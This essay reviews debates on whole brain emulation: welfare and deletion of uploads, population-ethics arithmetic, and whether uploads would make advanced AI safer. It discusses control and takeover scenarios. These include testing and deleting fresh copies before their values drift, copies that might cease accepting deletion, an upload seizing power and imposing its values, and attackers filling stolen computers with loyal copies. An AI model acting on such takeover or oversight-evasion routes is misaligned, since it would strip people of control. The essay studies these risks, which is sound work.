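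Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether it would be wrong to create anyone so dependent on others. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child. The child's body will contain an indestructible device that lets one man, Balthasar, change the child's personality or kill the child by pressing a button. Balthasar may accept the offer if everyone always acts justly, but not if everyone is cruel. Chomanski concludes that creating uploads is acceptable only if institutions can stop people from abusing this kind of power.

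He favours many competing institutions over a single central one, because an upload that depends on one provider for its survival is more vulnerable than one that can choose among many. Competition would help protect uploads from a provider that treats them badly, but it might not help against theft, since an upload that moves between ten providers gives ten companies a chance to keep a copy.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) lean tentatively towards open development of emulation technology, but they think the case for it also depends on security. Sharing the technology openly should make it safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may increase the danger if they can't.

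A law against deleting uploads wouldn't be enough to protect them, because an owner could obey it while running an upload for only one second every century. Gizmodo's account of Sandberg's views raises the questions of who would own a brain scan and whether an emulation would have a right to run at normal speed.

### The first emulations

Researchers will probably emulate animals long before they emulate a person, and nobody will be able to prove whether the emulated animals suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) therefore proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. He advises researchers to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). If pinching a real mouse's tail would be cruel, they shouldn't pinch the emulated one. They could also give emulated animals virtual painkillers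 or leave out the parts of the model that process pain.

This precaution adds little work compared with the rest of the project, and laboratories could extend their existing rules for animals. But researchers who leave out pain can't check whether the emulation responds to injury as a real mouse does. A faulty emulation might also suffer in ways that no real mouse could, for instance if an error kept its pain signals at their maximum, so rules written for healthy mice might not be strict enough.

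The first human emulations could also be faulty. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers would have a duty to look after brain-damaged ones. He argues that it would be wrong to switch off an emulation if it would be wrong to let a person with the same condition die. Researchers might then have to support many "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. At October 2026 prices, running one emulation on 20,000 chips for a year would cost about $480 million.

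Pausing a damaged emulation would cost far less than running it, because storage is much cheaper than computing, and the emulation might still be repaired later. Pausing seems the obvious choice if the emulation is in pain. But a pause that never ends has the same effect as deletion, so somebody would have to remain responsible for the file.

A person can consent to a scan of their own brain, although Sandberg compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Nobody can give this kind of consent for a generic emulation, which isn't a copy of any one person. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine one called Emma, whose makers combine the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as an incoherent average of their brains and passes through something like dreaming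 or psychosis before she can think clearly.

Her makers delete many versions of her along the way. They might call this self-defence, since a badly behaved emulation could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad answer that the early versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and that people who knowingly create a danger can hardly use it to justify the deletions.

### Would many poor uploads be a good outcome?

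Hanson defends the upload economy by arguing that uploads would choose to copy themselves even though the copies would be poorer, and that the copies would be glad to exist. An outsider who calls such lives worthless is overruling the judgment of the people who live them.

One objection is that lenders and competition would have selected uploads for holding these opinions, and almost any way of life would look good if we asked only people chosen for accepting it.

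Emma's case is worse, because her makers shape her attitudes directly. Bradley and Saad argue that she is exploited even if she happily works for nothing, since she never freely agreed to it. Hanson's lawyer was willing to work for little before anyone scanned her. But Hanson expected that someone might try to change uploads' values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning each experiment from the same starting point. He didn't advocate this and hoped it would be unnecessary.

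An upload that wants to go on living has a strong claim not to be deleted, whether or not it was selected for that wish. Evolution selected humans who want to stay alive, and few people think this makes their own wish to live irrelevant. An upload's contentment is much weaker evidence that somebody should create a million more like it.

Even if every life is worth living, people can disagree about whether more of them make up for lower incomes. The contract lawyer example began with a million lawyers earning $100,000 and ended with 100 million earning $10,000. Suppose each lawyer's welfare is

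welfare = ln(income / *c*)

where *c* is the income at which life is just worth living. The table adds up the welfare of all the lawyers and ignores their clients.

| Income at which life is just worth living | Total welfare of 1 million lawyers on $100,000 | Total welfare of 100 million lawyers on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 2.4 million | 10.5 million |
| $9,900 | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
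| $11,000 | 2.2 million | −9.5 million |

The larger population has more total welfare only if *c* is below about $9,770. So a small mistake about how good these lives are would reverse the answer, and the uploads' own testimony is a poor way to check. Someone who cares about average welfare would prefer the smaller population in all three rows. Parfit found it repugnant that enough lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones, but philosophers have struggled to find a theory that avoids this conclusion without leading to others just as strange.

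Income may also be a misleading measure of an upload's welfare, since virtual luxuries would cost almost nothing. Long working hours and frequent deletion might matter more.

Hanson expected some uploads to make copies that would probably fail, run out of money and be "evicted" from their hardware. He compared this to forgetting an evening at a party. The comparison is reasonable for an hour-old copy, because nearly everything it remembers survives in the original or other copies, but a copy that has spent ten years building its own friendships loses far more. Some supporters of emulation think deleting a copy can be acceptable if its memories survive elsewhere, while others think each copy immediately becomes a separate person, so deleting it is always a death.

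A law could let every copy refuse to be ended, whatever its original agreed to. The plumber in Hanson's talk makes a thousand copies each morning and keeps one. If 1% of the others refused, there would be about ten more plumbers a day, or 3,650 a year, and each would need an income. Such a law would make short-lived copies more expensive and give employers a reason to choose people unlikely to refuse.

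## Would emulation make advanced AI safer?

Emulation would probably come too late to make the first human-level AI safer. It might help if governments halted AI development long enough for emulation to catch up. Even then, emulation research could give AI developers useful ideas before it produced any uploads, and uploads could be dangerous themselves.

Supporters of the strategy hope it would make AI safer in two ways. First, an upload would be a machine intelligence with human values, because it would start out as a copy of a human. Engineers could gradually make it cleverer than any person without having to design good values from scratch. Second, uploads could do the safety research. Engineers would upload a few trusted scientists, run the copies faster than a human brain and ask them to work out how to make other AI safe.

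Even some supporters of emulation expect other AI to follow it. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point" but thinks it may help people build safe AI.

### Would an upload keep its human values?

Hanson's economics requires only that uploads work as well as people on mild drugs, but an upload trusted with enormous power would have to meet a much higher standard. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an AI-assisted forum post by djbinder based mainly on the 2025 report, warns that slightly wrong learning rules might affect an upload much as long-term drug use affects a person, leaving it recognisable but with changed emotions and personality.

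Modellers might make this worse by using machine learning to fill gaps in their data. A forum post from mid-2026, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that such training can easily make a model more capable without making it more human. The model might behave like the person it copied for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as it learned in ways no human does. Tests could catch some of this divergence, but a test of someone's values would have to cover years of experience, as well as situations that no person has ever faced.

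Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy. The post's author expects an upload to be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. It might damage its own values while trying to make itself smarter, or power might corrupt it. The author would still take the risk, but only because they think AGI will otherwise probably kill everyone.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests a safeguard. Engineers could save an upload in a known state and test copies of it in staged situations. They could then use only fresh copies of that saved state and delete each one before its values had time to change.

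This would work better for a guard than for a scientist, because short-lived copies lose whatever they learn. The safeguard also does little for the first hope, because an upload can't become far more intelligent than any human while staying in its tested state.

### Could the research speed up AI?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that research towards emulation might first produce brain-inspired AI. Developers could borrow some of the brain's methods without copying a whole person, and so without copying anyone's values, and they might understand the resulting AI poorly.

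The 2026 post develops this argument. Its author thinks that solving emulation completely would be very good, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. Researchers will have working models of parts of the brain long before they have an upload, and AI companies are better placed than the researchers to turn those models into products.

Researchers could try to avoid the danger by building only frozen emulations, which can't learn. But the author likens a frozen emulation to a person who can think for only a minute, and expects it to be about as useful as a current language model. An emulation that could do original research would need the brain's learning rules, which are also what an AI developer would most want.

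Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* takes a more relaxed view. It reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene, a longtime promoter of emulation, discussed the question and concluded that the findings might not help AI research much, because copying a brain doesn't require understanding its algorithms. As in Hanson's comparison with porting software, though, copying would still require a good model of how synapses learn.

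The memo tries to put a number on the side effect. It estimates that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

so a $100 million investment in emulation would bring AI forward by about a day. The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days.

The 3% is a guess, though the history of AI gives it some support. Of the 20 major deep learning innovations listed in the memo, only two drew heavily on neuroscience, and the more recent of those dates from 1989. But according to the 2026 post, AI has borrowed so little because neuroscience hasn't yet advanced far enough to offer much of use. If so, the past is a poor guide to what a successful emulation project would reveal.

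An average effect of one day can also come from a small chance of a much larger effect. The memo considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience will make a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. If $100 million buys a proportional share of that chance, it has about a one in 700 chance of bringing AI forward by five years. The average is then only 2.6 days, but a human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars by Schons's estimate, and spending on that scale would carry a much larger risk.

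Investors are already paying for brain research to improve AI. The AI startup Flourish reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026), more than ten times what the emulation field spends in a year. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, Flourish wants to build AI that learns continuously and uses far less power than today's language models. It would be eager to use anything that emulation researchers discovered about learning. But if Flourish finds the brain's learning algorithm first, an emulation project will have fewer dangerous findings left to reveal.

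### Is mapping safer than emulating?

Some brain research might help safety more than it helps AI developers. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a defender of connectomics, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which would be dangerous to publish. He attributes human drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion, to a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain.

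He estimates that neuroscientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so they would need several centuries to finish. A whole-brain wiring map could show them which groups to study first. They might then learn how to give an AI some of the drives that make people kind, without uploading anyone.

This use of brain mapping is more promising than either of the original hopes because it doesn't require a working emulation. But someone would have to recognise compassion in a wiring diagram and reproduce it in a very different kind of mind, and nobody has shown that this is possible. The defender of connectomics still agrees with the post's main point about projects that aim for a complete human emulation.

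### Copies that act as one

Shulman worries most about uploads acting together. He defines a superorganism as a group of uploads who are each willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. Such a group could make full use of short-lived copies, so he expects it to outcompete uploads that want to stay alive.

A superorganism could also staff an army, a police force and a civil service with copies that all had the same loyalties. A human dictator depends on soldiers who might refuse an order, whereas a dictator with an army of copies could test the original soldier's obedience in advance.

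Shulman imagines two countries, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat it as temporary, because it could replace the dead with new copies after rebuilding the hardware.

The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Two rival groups could set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, each able to raise the alarm independently. Limiting the inspectors to short public messages would make it hard for them to pass on secrets, and regularly restoring them to a saved state would erase any they had learned. This might make a treaty banning dangerous AI much easier to enforce.

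According to Shulman, Bostrom had identified two ways uploads might ruin humanity's future. One upload might make itself more intelligent and impose bad values on everyone, or competition among uploads might gradually eliminate things like happiness and humour. Shulman thinks superorganisms make the first outcome more likely and the second less likely.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson links Shulman's paper to the Singularity Institute's view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. In his own economics, Hanson assumes many competing families of copies, whose members gradually grow apart. Shulman proposes to deal with this by deleting copies, which works only if the copies keep accepting deletion.

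An army of copies would also need a lot of hardware. Shulman imagines a government with one loyal copy for every other resident, but all the world's AI chips could not currently run enough copies to do this in a small town. In the early years, the danger would come from a few copies in important posts, such as posts that control AI training.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg link the risk of conflict to computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power from theft. If they can't, an attacker could take over other people's computers and fill them with loyal copies, making emulation more likely to destabilise relations between countries. Like Hanson, they also think emulation would be safer if it arrived earlier, because its effects would be more gradual.

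### One dangerous transition or two?

Another problem, which Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*, is that uploads wouldn't remove the danger from other AI. Somebody would probably still build such AI later, so the world would go through two risky transitions instead of one.

Let *a* be the risk of disaster if AI comes first, *e* the risk from uploads, and *b* the risk from AI if uploads are already there to help. Starting with uploads is safer only if

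*e* + (1 − *e*) × *b* < *a*

For example, if AI alone carries a 20% risk and uploads carry a 10% risk, the uploads must nearly halve the later risk from AI, to below about 11%, to make up for the risk they add. If uploads carried only a 1% risk, reducing the later risk to just over 19% would be enough. The strategy therefore depends heavily on how safe the uploads are.

### How many uploads could the world run?

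The memo's estimate that the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 uploads at the end of 2026 relies on the forecast *AI 2027*. If governments or companies set aside 1% of the chips, they could run about 20 uploads, or between 10 and 40 given the memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per upload.

If twenty uploads each ran at five times human speed, and fresh copies of a rested state kept working around the clock, they could put in as many hours as about 420 people working 40 hours a week. Renting the chips would cost about $9.6 billion a year at October 2026 prices, while hiring 420 human professionals at $200 an hour would cost less than $200 million.

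The human professionals would have human values too, so uploads would be worth the extra money only if copying the very best researchers, or getting results sooner, mattered enormously. The same chips could run 25,000 to 50,000 copies of a leading AI model, though people might not trust those copies to do safety research.

The figure of 20 is a poor guide to a world in which uploads exist. If the supply of computing power doubled every two years until 2046, 1% of it could run about 20,000 uploads. But AI could use the same chips, so running uploads would still mean giving up a much larger number of AI workers.

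### Who still supports the strategy?

When Schons began working on emulation, he mainly wanted to reduce the risks from advanced AI. He hoped that transferring thought and behaviour from human brains into AI models would make them act more in line with human values. In 2026 Schons wrote that he was "less certain about this assumption", because AI was developing so quickly. He now emphasises science and medicine more. He also hopes that emulations will reveal how the brain solves computing problems so that engineers can use its solutions elsewhere, which is what the critics fear.

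Eon, which has a commercial interest in emulation, still links it to AI, promoting its work under the title *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. The company says it can scan one cubic millimetre of brain a month and is getting faster. At the current rate, scanning a human brain would take 100,000 years.

A commenter on the 2026 post gives a better defence. Researchers can check emulation's progress by comparing an emulated mouse with a real one, and they could move on to monkeys before trying a human. It is much harder to tell whether a new kind of AI is becoming safer. The commenter thinks emulation has almost no chance of beating AI companies in an open race, but would be the safest thing to fund if governments banned AGI research.

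The post's author replies that emulation research is itself AGI research. During a ban, someone could take the emulated mouse, enlarge its cortex and train the result into a powerful AI. A ban that allowed emulation would therefore have to require that the mouse models stay secret, or it might lead to the kind of AI it was meant to prevent. The mouse tests would also provide little evidence about whether a human's values could survive great power.

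The memo estimates that investing $100 million in emulation now would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million. To get this figure, djbinder multiplies three guesses:

- a 1% chance that the world halts AI development and uploads would be useful
- a 0.3% chance that the investment gets uploads finished before the halt collapses
- a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk if it does

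Nobody knows any of these numbers well. Someone who thought a useful halt was ten times as likely would get three in 100,000. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the research speeds up AI or that the uploads themselves cause a disaster.
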